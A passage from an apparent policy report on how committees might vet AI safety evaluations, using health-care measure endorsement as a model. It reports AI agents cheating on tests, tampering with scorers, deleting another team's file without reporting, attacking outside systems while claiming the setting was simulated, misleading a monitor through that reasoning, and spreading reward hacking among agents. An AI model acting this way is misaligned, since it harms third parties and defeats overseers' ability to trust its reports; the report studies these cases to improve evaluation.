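Pilot data might not have revealed the connection either. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic first reported the problem on 30 July, when it described three incidents among 141,006 runs. It found the January incident later, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A committee could require a steward to check before every run that the test computer can't reach the internet. Somebody would then have to confirm that the steward did so, which is closer to accrediting a laboratory than to endorsing a test.

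A specification also has to define cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking skill. In the baseline runs, which had no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files.

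About 15% of the baseline runs therefore passed by cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs. The two audits covered different models, and newer models may be better at finding shortcuts. The auditors may also have defined cheating differently. NIST's definition includes using information that wouldn't be available in the setting the test imitates. A real hacker can search the internet, so an auditor has to decide which searches count as cheating.

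The exact instructions also affect the cheating rate. When Kouremetis tried a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. If a steward reported a cheating rate without the wording of the prompt, a careful committee would ask for it.

### Reliability: 4.1% against 8.0%

Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0%, so a buyer might conclude that Neon cheats twice as often.

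Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the usual choice, the standard error is about 1.7 points (the width of 6.6 divided by 3.92). That is roughly how much the score would typically change if Gray Swan wrote a new set of similar scenarios. With 25 scenarios, it implies a standard deviation of about 8.4 points between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20 would produce about that much variation.

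Suppose Neon's score is equally precise. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.7² + 1.7²), or about 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap of 3.9 points then runs from −0.8 to 8.6. Neon might cheat much more than Opus 5.5, or slightly less. (Neon's score is probably less precise, because higher cheating rates usually vary more between scenarios, so the true interval may be wider.)

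This calculation does not account for both models facing the same scenarios. Some scenarios raise every model's rate, perhaps because the shortcut is obvious. A paired comparison subtracts one model's rate from the other's within each scenario before averaging, so this shared effect cancels. The standard error of the gap becomes √(2 × 1.7² × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two models' rates across scenarios.

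| Correlation between the models | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.4 points | −0.8 to 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 points | 0.6 to 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 points | 1.8 to 6.0 |

The same data could therefore settle the ranking of the two models or leave it in doubt. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its results by model and environment, so other researchers can at least compare the models within each environment. But there are only 11 environments, and if scenarios in the same environment tend to give similar results, the 25 scenarios contain less information than the calculation assumes.

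The tracker is much better at separating models with very different rates than models with similar ones. The formula for hospital scores gives a reliability of about 0.92 if the true rates of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 17 points and the typical standard error is 5 points. Among the leading models, the true standard deviation might be only 2 points. With a standard error of 1.7 points, reliability for that group would be 0.58, just below Battelle's threshold of 0.6.

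Kouremetis's audit has a similar problem with individual models. Its 1,518 runs equal 22 models times 23 tasks times three prompts, so each model apparently tried each task once with each prompt. With only 23 runs per prompt, one more cheat raises a model's rate for that prompt by over four points. Kouremetis reports that the anti-cheating prompts made four models cheat more, but some of those increases may be due to chance.

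A test that is too small can also contribute to a bad release. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Mythos 5 was the model in the most serious of the four incidents, and Anthropic now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

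A committee would have asked in advance how small a difference the tests could detect. When a gap is within normal variation, the two versions may be equally safe, or the test may be too small to tell them apart. If scores varied as much between scenarios as they do in Gray Swan's test, detecting a true gap of 4 points 80% of the time would take about 70 scenarios. A paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 35.

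### Validity: what the score measures

Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, and Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That agent was reckless, but it would not necessarily edit its own test results.

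Two models with the same score could therefore pose different risks. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite construct separately, and a committee could easily ask for this. It might also object to claims about constructs broader than the one tested. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said of the results that "you want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default", but alignment covers much more than whether a model cheats on 25 tasks.

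The committee would also want to see how the score relates to other scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same property should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). The simplest model of these relationships treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden properties plus error.

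The main hidden property to worry about in safety tests is general ability. A strong model may cheat less on ordinary tasks because it can do them honestly. On harder tasks, it might cheat as often as a weaker model does on easy ones. If cheating scores had a correlation of −0.9 with general ability, ability would account for 81% of their variation, and the test would add little to a ranking of the models by ability. A steward can calculate this correlation in an afternoon, so a committee has no reason to accept a submission without it. OpenAI's honeypot test handles the problem better because its tasks are very hard or impossible for every model.

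Two models could also tie on an index of safety tests but differ widely when someone grades by hand how they behave in real work. Reviewers wouldn't find this gap by reading about the index, so someone would have to do the grading.

### Validity: whether testers can recognise cheating

Hospitals check their data against patients' charts, and AI testers need a similar check on how they decide that a run involved cheating. Usually another AI model makes that decision by reading the transcript. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge, hidden extra tests and a detector of edited files with each other and with human review, using programming problems where agents could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

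Ambiguous cases are harder to judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants cheats that software can detect automatically. This removes most of the doubt about whether an agent used a planted cheat. But an agent that invents its own cheat could escape detection, so the method measures something narrower than cheating in general.

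Detection errors matter most for models that rarely cheat. A cheating detector as accurate as the software for the pneumonia measures (96% sensitivity, 93% specificity) would give a score of about 8% to a model that truly cheats in 1% of runs, because it would wrongly flag 7% of the honest runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is some reassurance, because a detector that often flagged that model's honest runs would have produced a higher score.

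Missed cheating is harder to rule out. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. Its researchers checked the monitor against cases people had found by hand, but still describe the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false accusations but doesn't find the cases its software missed.

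A model's own explanations can also mislead the judge. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. After this example, a committee should consider testing a detector with and without the model's reasoning. It would be less likely to think of this test than to notice that a steward hadn't reported the detector's error rates.

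### Validity: models that recognise a test

AI testers worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, which would make its score too favourable. Anthropic's security exercises show that a score can also be too unfavourable.

After the incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but treated the people or companies as bots or actors.

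The 31% is hard to interpret because the models were right that the environment was a simulation. Attacking only simulated targets does no harm, but a model that convinces itself a real target is simulated is dangerous, and Mythos 5 did roughly that in the real incident. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated auditor in the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

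The model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish why it acted as it did. Anthropic took the transcript of the real incident, edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and restarted the model from that point. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief, but later regretted making such a strong claim based on what the model wrote.

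A committee could ask how often models mention that they may be in a test, and whether scores differ in those runs. This would reveal obvious cases but miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. Anthropic expects that more capable models may recognise tests and selectively behave better in them.

A committee might not have predicted the incidents either. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted way to succeed, and its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Reviewers would have had to think of that combination themselves, because the description of the tests would not have included it.

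### Validity: from one agent to many

Evidence about a single AI agent doesn't automatically apply to a team of agents, because a model can behave differently in a group. The same caution is needed when applying evidence about hospitals to individual doctors.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

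These results are more convincing than a comparison of existing systems, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. They suggest that even an accurate rate from isolated runs can be far too low for a company with hundreds of agents sharing their work. A committee would catch this if the steward had to specify the intended use. It could endorse the test for single agents and require new evidence for teams.

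### Feasibility: easy to run, hard to read

AI testers can run a model another thousand times to make its score more precise, a large advantage over hospitals, which can't obtain more stroke patients for that purpose. Health care committees also can't ask hospitals to try gaming a measure before it comes into use, but AI reviewers can do something close to that.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws from past cases of cheating on benchmarks and turns them into a checklist for designers. It also introduces BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the task. A committee that required an audit like this with every submission could find faults that neither the steward nor the reviewers had thought of.

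Reading the results is less feasible. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. To look for similar cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. People can check only a tiny sample of that many records, so the work needed to get the data depends on how much a committee trusts the software that reviews them.

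Confidentiality is another obstacle. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A committee would therefore need confidential access to judge whether the scenarios match their description, and the public couldn't repeat that check.

### Catastrophes leave no outcomes to check against

Health care measures are easier to check against outcomes than the most important AI safety evaluations. A steward who claims that fast treatment helps stroke patients can follow thousands of them and count how many are left disabled. Even with such data, the answer may be disputed, as with SEP-1. The most important AI safety evaluations concern events that have never happened or are so rare that there is almost no outcome data.

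Suppose 20 models are in use for a year, and a test gives ten of them bad scores. Suppose the test is right, and each of those ten has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that year, while the others have none. The chance that no catastrophe occurs is still about 90% (0.99 to the power of ten). If none occurs, the record for that year will look the same as if the test were worthless. Waiting for better data isn't acceptable, because the data would consist of catastrophes.

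Other safety fields rely partly on reports of smaller harms. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of problems after vaccination, which helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines. Those cases led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. AI testers could check whether models with high cheating scores cause more trouble for their users. They could start with public complaints, but a popular model will attract more of them even if it is safer, so researchers would also need to know how much people use each model.

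This approach works best for ordinary cheating, which happens often enough to be counted. It is much weaker for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Minor incidents may have different causes from major ones, and a model could do well in everyday work and still be dangerous if one determined user misused it.

Testers can also create known bad cases. For example, any good test of cheating should give a bad score to the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to cheat. Chemists check their instruments in much the same way, with samples whose contents they already know. But a model trained to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that learned to by accident, so passing this check is a minimum requirement for a test.

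For the most serious dangers, endorsement would therefore rest largely on expert judgement and indirect evidence. A hospital measure can also start with such evidence, but its steward can collect better evidence before the maintenance review. The steward of a test for catastrophic risks might have little new evidence to add five years later.

### A mock review of the cheating test

Suppose Gray Swan submitted its cheating test for two uses, to warn companies about agents that often cheat on ordinary tasks and to clear new models for release. A committee using Battelle's three ratings might fill in its review like this.

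| Criterion | Assessment | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | Scores differ by up to 62 points, and a model trained to cheat also attacked a simulated company | Met |
| Specification | The score is clearly defined, but it combines several kinds of misbehaviour | Not met but fixable |
| Reliability | 25 scenarios can separate a rate of 4% from 40%, but may not separate 4% from 8% | Met for warnings, not met for close rankings |
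| Validity | The case depends on the detector's accuracy, the link with general ability and whether models recognise the test | Not met but fixable |
| Feasibility | Gray Swan has already scored 20 models, though reviewers need confidential access to the scenarios | Met |
| Use | The tracker is new, so there is no record of its effects | Not yet due |

The committee should endorse the test, with conditions, for issuing warnings and reject it for clearing releases. If an agent cheats in half of its runs, a company has good reason to avoid it, even if the true rate is 40% or 60%. A low score is less informative because the detector may have missed some cheating, the model may have recognised the test, or the model may behave worse on harder tasks or in a team. Any of these could make a dangerous model look safe, and a regulator who relied on the score to clear a release would have no margin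 for such errors.

The endorsement would have five conditions:

- Gray Swan reports separate rates for tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal and crossing boundaries.
- It compares models scenario by scenario, and presents two models as tied if the interval for the gap includes zero.
- People who don't know which model they are reading check a random sample of runs, including runs that the detector passed. If they find no missed cheating in 150 of those, the true rate of missed cheating is probably below 2%.
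- It calculates how closely the scores follow general ability, and adds tasks that even the strongest models can't finish honestly.
- It tests a model that someone has trained to cheat, and reports how often each model writes that it may be in a test.

A sceptical member could reasonably vote no until the check on the detector is complete, because every score depends on the detector. The other conditions can wait for the next review, since they mostly affect how much users can infer from small differences and low scores. Until then, the label might read, "Endorsed for warning buyers about single agents that often cheat on ordinary tasks, but not for ranking models with similar scores or approving a release."

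## Who checks AI safety evaluations now

No public body is required to carry out a review like the one imagined for Gray Swan's test. Several existing arrangements do part of this work, but most examine the developer or the model. Those that examine the test have little power to stop anyone from using it. The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Check | What it examines | Who decides | Written criteria? | Can a test fail? |
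| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and international guidance | How testers choose and run tests | Each tester | Yes, the US guide in draft | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer, including the rigour of its tests | The EU's AI Office | Yes, but broad | Only as part of a case against the developer |
| California and New York laws | What the developer publishes and reports | State authorities | Mainly for disclosure | No |
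| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor | No established ones for judging tests | Not directly |
| Classified US cyber benchmark | The model | The director of the National Security Agency | Secret | Not at the hands of an outside body |
| Peer review | A paper that describes the test | Reviewers for a journal or conference | Broad | Yes, but people can still use it |
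| Outside review of a risk report | The developer's conclusion | A reviewer whom the developer invites | Rarely | No, but the reviewer can criticise it |

### Guidance from NIST

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated benchmarks known as AI 800-2. The guide is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST also asked readers which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging. A committee that adopted the draft as its criteria could reject tests for not following practices that NIST itself was unsure about.

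The comment period for the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, but an international guide published in July still cited that draft. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research into the reliability of AI agents, is one of the few outsiders can read. NIST's *New Report* announced a companion publication that covers statistical methods for benchmarks.

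The most serious decisions often depend on uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do something, compared with what they could do with, say, an internet search. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a claim about uplift. On 24 November NIST published a draft on such studies and invited comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Companies have therefore been making decisions about uplift without final federal guidance on how to measure it.

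The NIST centre that writes this guidance also tests models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and its new name is abbreviated as CAISSI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

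Outsiders can no longer see much of this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had still not resumed the reports, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre may be running excellent tests, but outside researchers can't check unpublished results for errors.

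The centre also helps others to build tests. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry and the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Helping to produce a benchmark is different from reviewing it, but a buyer could easily mistake the government's involvement for a finding that the benchmark is valid.

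### Guidance from an international network

The United States also belongs to a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who want to use existing tests. It recommends that they write down what each benchmark claims to measure and how well the available evidence supports the claim, and that they read the test items where possible. They should also check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, that it has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and that its answers are unlikely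 to be in the models' training data. If software grades the models' answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

This is close to what an endorsement committee would do, except that each evaluator does it alone and publishes no verdict that others could use.

The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that have decided releases. It covers automated tests, largely of what a model can do, and excludes tests of safeguards, expert assessments, uplift studies and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It leaves tests of agents mainly to other documents, including an example protocol from METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI's honeypot test and Gray Swan's cheating test are outside its scope for both reasons, because they measure how likely agents are to behave in a certain way. The network also excludes the interpretation of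 results, the stage when somebody decides whether a score justifies a release.

Members of the network have tested models jointly since 2024. When several institutes run the same tasks on the same model, they can see how much the scores depend on who ran the test. But developers don't have to submit their own tests to this check. Agreement between institutes would also show only that a test is repeatable, not that it is valid.

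### What the EU code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets the most demanding criteria in its safety chapter. Developers who sign the code promise to conduct their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

| Requirement | Definition | Evidence that a developer might offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting", with no flaws in method that could undermine them | Large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test data out of training, close reading of outputs |
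| External validity | Results are calibrated so that they can be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | A description of the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give "consistent model evaluation results" | Peer review, replication by outsiders, or secure release of the materials to the EU's AI Office |

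The suggested evidence for external validity is much weaker than the definition requires. A developer can describe in detail how a simulated company differs from a real one without showing that behaviour in the simulation predicts behaviour in the real one. The equivalent in health care would be accepting the stroke measure because its steward had thoroughly described an emergency department. The code gives these types of evidence only as examples, so the AI Office could ask for more.

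The code also requires outside evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They must be experts in the risk and in testing, have secure systems, and agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The developer has to give them adequate access, information and time, which under the code means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But their task is to evaluate the model, and the code doesn't require them to check the developer's own tests, though they might discover that those tests are poor.

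A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on "light-weight" benchmarks. The other conditions, such as having no known differences that would materially raise the risk, offer some protection, but a poor benchmark could still help exempt a model from better tests.

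Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. Its AI Office might use these powers against a developer with bad tests, but it doesn't have to approve a test before the developer relies on it. If it did find against one developer, others wouldn't necessarily learn which tests to avoid.

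An earlier proposal came closer to endorsement than the code does. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), then fellows at the research organisation RAND, found that no standards existed to promote the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations. They named four qualities that evaluations should have, including the three now in the code. They also proposed a European taskforce on evaluation standards, which the code does not create.

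### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). None of these duties requires anyone to review the developers' safety tests. Outsiders can criticise the tests named in a published framework, but the developer can ignore the criticism.

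Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could pass such an audit even if its safety tests were unsound. An ambitious auditor might ask why the developer trusts its tests, but would need criteria for judging the answer. If each auditor invented its own criteria, the same test could pass at one company and fail at another.

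The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That leaves less than four weeks to decide what the auditors will examine.

Three major proposals are before Congress, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

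| Proposal | Main difference | Who would vet the tests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The new regulator, if anyone |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before an advanced model's release | The new regulator, if anyone |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The new regulator, with staff who can watch the tests |

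The difference in the last row could be important because an evaluator inside a company might notice faults that a written submission doesn't mention, such as a wrong network setting. The tests would matter most under MONITOR, because a bad test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous model onto it. In each case the regulator would both choose the tests and rely on them, whereas health care separates the two roles.

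These proposals may not advance quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), campaign groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards set by the government and for independent evaluations and audits. They didn't ask for anyone to review the evaluations themselves.

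### Peer review, checklists and invited reviewers

Peer review is the oldest of the voluntary checks, and reviewers can reject a paper. Still, the benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found many gaps had all passed peer review. Conference reviewers decide whether a paper is a worthwhile contribution to research, and a paper can meet that standard even if its benchmark is too imprecise to compare two similar models. Reviewers don't consider whether a company should use the benchmark to approve a release, and the company can use it even if they reject the paper.

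Checklists make the criteria more explicit. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into recommendations for designers. The network gives some of the same advice, such as measuring the parts of a composite construct separately, and refers testers to published advice on building rigorous benchmarks for agents. A designer who fills in a checklist is much like a steward who attests that the evidence hasn't changed. Checklists will help honest designers find faults in their own work, but someone else has to check the answers of designers who aren't honest.

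Evaluators have started to set standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association formed in 2025, published a standard with minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Like accreditation, the standard applies to the evaluator rather than to the evaluation.

Outside reviewers of risk reports look at how a developer reasons from its tests to a conclusion. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. It broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. Such a review can catch a mistake that endorsement would miss, such as drawing too strong a conclusion from a sound test. But each review covers only one report, and the developer chooses whether to invite it.

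### The case for replication and competition

Some researchers might prefer to improve this scattered system instead of adding an endorser. They would publish tests, have others repeat them, and let several evaluators compete.

Openness has already helped people find faults that no committee was looking for. Because Cybench is public, Kouremetis could audit it for cheating without the designers' permission or a committee vote, and readers could compare his findings with NIST's. If a committee had endorsed Cybench first, users might have been slower to believe him.

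Disagreement between tests can also improve the tests. Weidinger and colleagues cite early thermometers, whose conflicting readings showed that makers needed a more reliable liquid. Scientists later learned more about temperature itself by trying to calibrate thermometers. An official who had endorsed one thermometer at the start might have delayed this progress. But Weidinger and colleagues argue for central institutions too. They describe experiments at the US food regulator in which volunteers ate suspect chemicals over several years, and doubt that anyone could have organised the experiments without a single agency.

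The statistical argument for using several evaluators depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of dangerous models detect every test and behave safely in it, while each evaluator still misses 20% overall. The table compares the two cases, assuming that false alarms are independent in both.

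| Rule for blocking a release | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, shared blind spot | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three can block | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

Extra evaluators therefore protect very well against a mistake that only one of them makes, such as a wrong network setting, but poorly against a model that recognises tests. An endorser wouldn't necessarily do better with such a model, but it could require every test to check for this problem.

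Competition between evaluators produces results, but a regulator still has to choose a rule for combining them. In the table's example, letting any evaluator block a release would stop more than a quarter of safe models, and requiring two to agree would miss many more of the dangerous ones.

### When the tests disagree or nobody can publish them

Most decision-makers can't weigh conflicting test results. A hospital choosing between two Claude models is unlikely to have staff who can explain why Anthropic's two honesty tests give conflicting results about them. A developer with several scores can also advertise the best one. Endorsing tests for stated uses would help if decision-makers could then tell which test suited which decision. Endorsing both tests for the same use wouldn't help much, so an endorsement committee would need to compare competing tests, as the National Quality Forum did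 with measures.

Replication also tends to come too late. Before a release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access, and the developer may reach a conclusion within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra. NTIA considered replicable methods generally desirable for independent evaluations, but warned that trade secrets could make replication difficult.

Some tests have to stay secret for better reasons. Publishing questions about making biological weapons could help someone make one. The network also suggests keeping ordinary test items private, as Gray Swan does. NIST runs a similar voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme would begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover the most dangerous abilities.

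The public cannot replicate a secret test, but several trusted evaluators could. Under the EU code, a developer can similarly show reproducibility by giving its materials securely to the AI Office. The choice for secret tests is therefore between one trusted reviewer, several, and none.

The US government's main test of AI models' hacking ability currently has no outside check. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House finalised the voluntary framework by early August,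 according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, a test that outsiders can't examine already strongly influences which models people can use.

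The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies still make the final decision. This would be a form of endorsement for secret tests. It seems practical because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts.

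The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they would have little reason to favour an easy test. But they work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be reviewing their own customer's test.

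## Conflicts of interest and capture

A review body that is independent of the companies it judges can still depend on a donor, a government customer or the few experts who know the subject. The best-known scandal in health care endorsement began with a committee co-chair who had private contracts with a company.

### The Denham case

Charles Denham, a patient safety consultant, co-chaired the National Quality Forum's Safe Practices Committee in 2006, 2009 and 2010. The committee recommended practices for hospitals, such as ways to prevent infections, rather than reviewing quality measures. Hospitals widely adopted the practices it recommended.

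ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, later reported much of this story, using a meeting transcript and interviews. In 2008 Denham's business signed two contracts with Cardinal Health, worth $11.6 million in total. CareFusion, then a Cardinal subsidiary, sold ChloraPrep, a skin antiseptic that combines 2% chlorhexidine with alcohol. ChloraPrep had sales of $193 million in 2010, so a recommendation for its formula could easily have been worth more than the contracts.

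The committee met on 19 August 2009. When members disclosed their financial relationships, Denham didn't mention the contracts. He twice brought up a forthcoming study of a 2% chlorhexidine antiseptic. The study, whose authors all reported ties to Cardinal Health, found that ChloraPrep reduced surgical infections by 41% compared with a common alternative.

Members agreed that chlorhexidine worked, but they never discussed whether one concentration was better than another. Peter Pronovost, an expert on infections from central lines (thin tubes inserted into a vein), suggested following federal guidelines, which listed 2% chlorhexidine as the preferred cleanser but allowed others. The text then changed twice.

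| Recommendation | Draft, late 2009 | Final report, April 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing skin for surgery | ChloraPrep's formula | No particular formula |
| Preventing infections from central lines | Chlorhexidine, at no particular concentration | ChloraPrep's formula |

The first change followed an objection from 3M, which makes a competing product. A separate Forum panel reviewed the evidence and found no clear support for one skin antiseptic over another. But the formula for central lines wasn't in the draft, so 3M couldn't have objected to it.

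In January 2014 CareFusion agreed to pay $40.1 million to settle a former vice president's whistleblower case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CareFusion to Pay the Government $40.1 Million to Resolve Allegations* says the government alleged that the $11.6 million was a kickback to make Denham recommend and promote ChloraPrep. The settlement also covered claims that CareFusion had promoted ChloraPrep for unapproved uses.

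In 2015 Denham and two organisations he ran agreed to pay $1 million to settle the allegations, and the government excluded all three from federal health programmes. Like the earlier announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles False Claims Act Allegations Against Patient Safety Consultant* states that the claims are only allegations and nobody has determined liability. Denham called the accusation "blatantly false" and said the contracts were for performance models and software to reduce infections.

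It is well documented that Denham had the contracts and did not mention them at the meeting, and that the final report recommended a formula the committee hadn't agreed on. The evidence does not establish that the payments were bribes or that Denham put the formula into the final text. The federal guidelines' preference for 2% chlorhexidine could innocently explain the recommendation, although Patrick Romano, another committee member, told ProPublica that improper commercial influence was likely.

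### How disclosure failed and what the Forum changed

The Forum already required committee members to complete a disclosure form and asked them about their finances at meetings. Both steps relied on members to tell the truth. Christine Cassel, the Forum's president, said of Denham, "He clearly lied." The Leapfrog Group, which surveys hospitals about safety and had made Denham chair of a similar committee, said he hadn't told it about CareFusion either.

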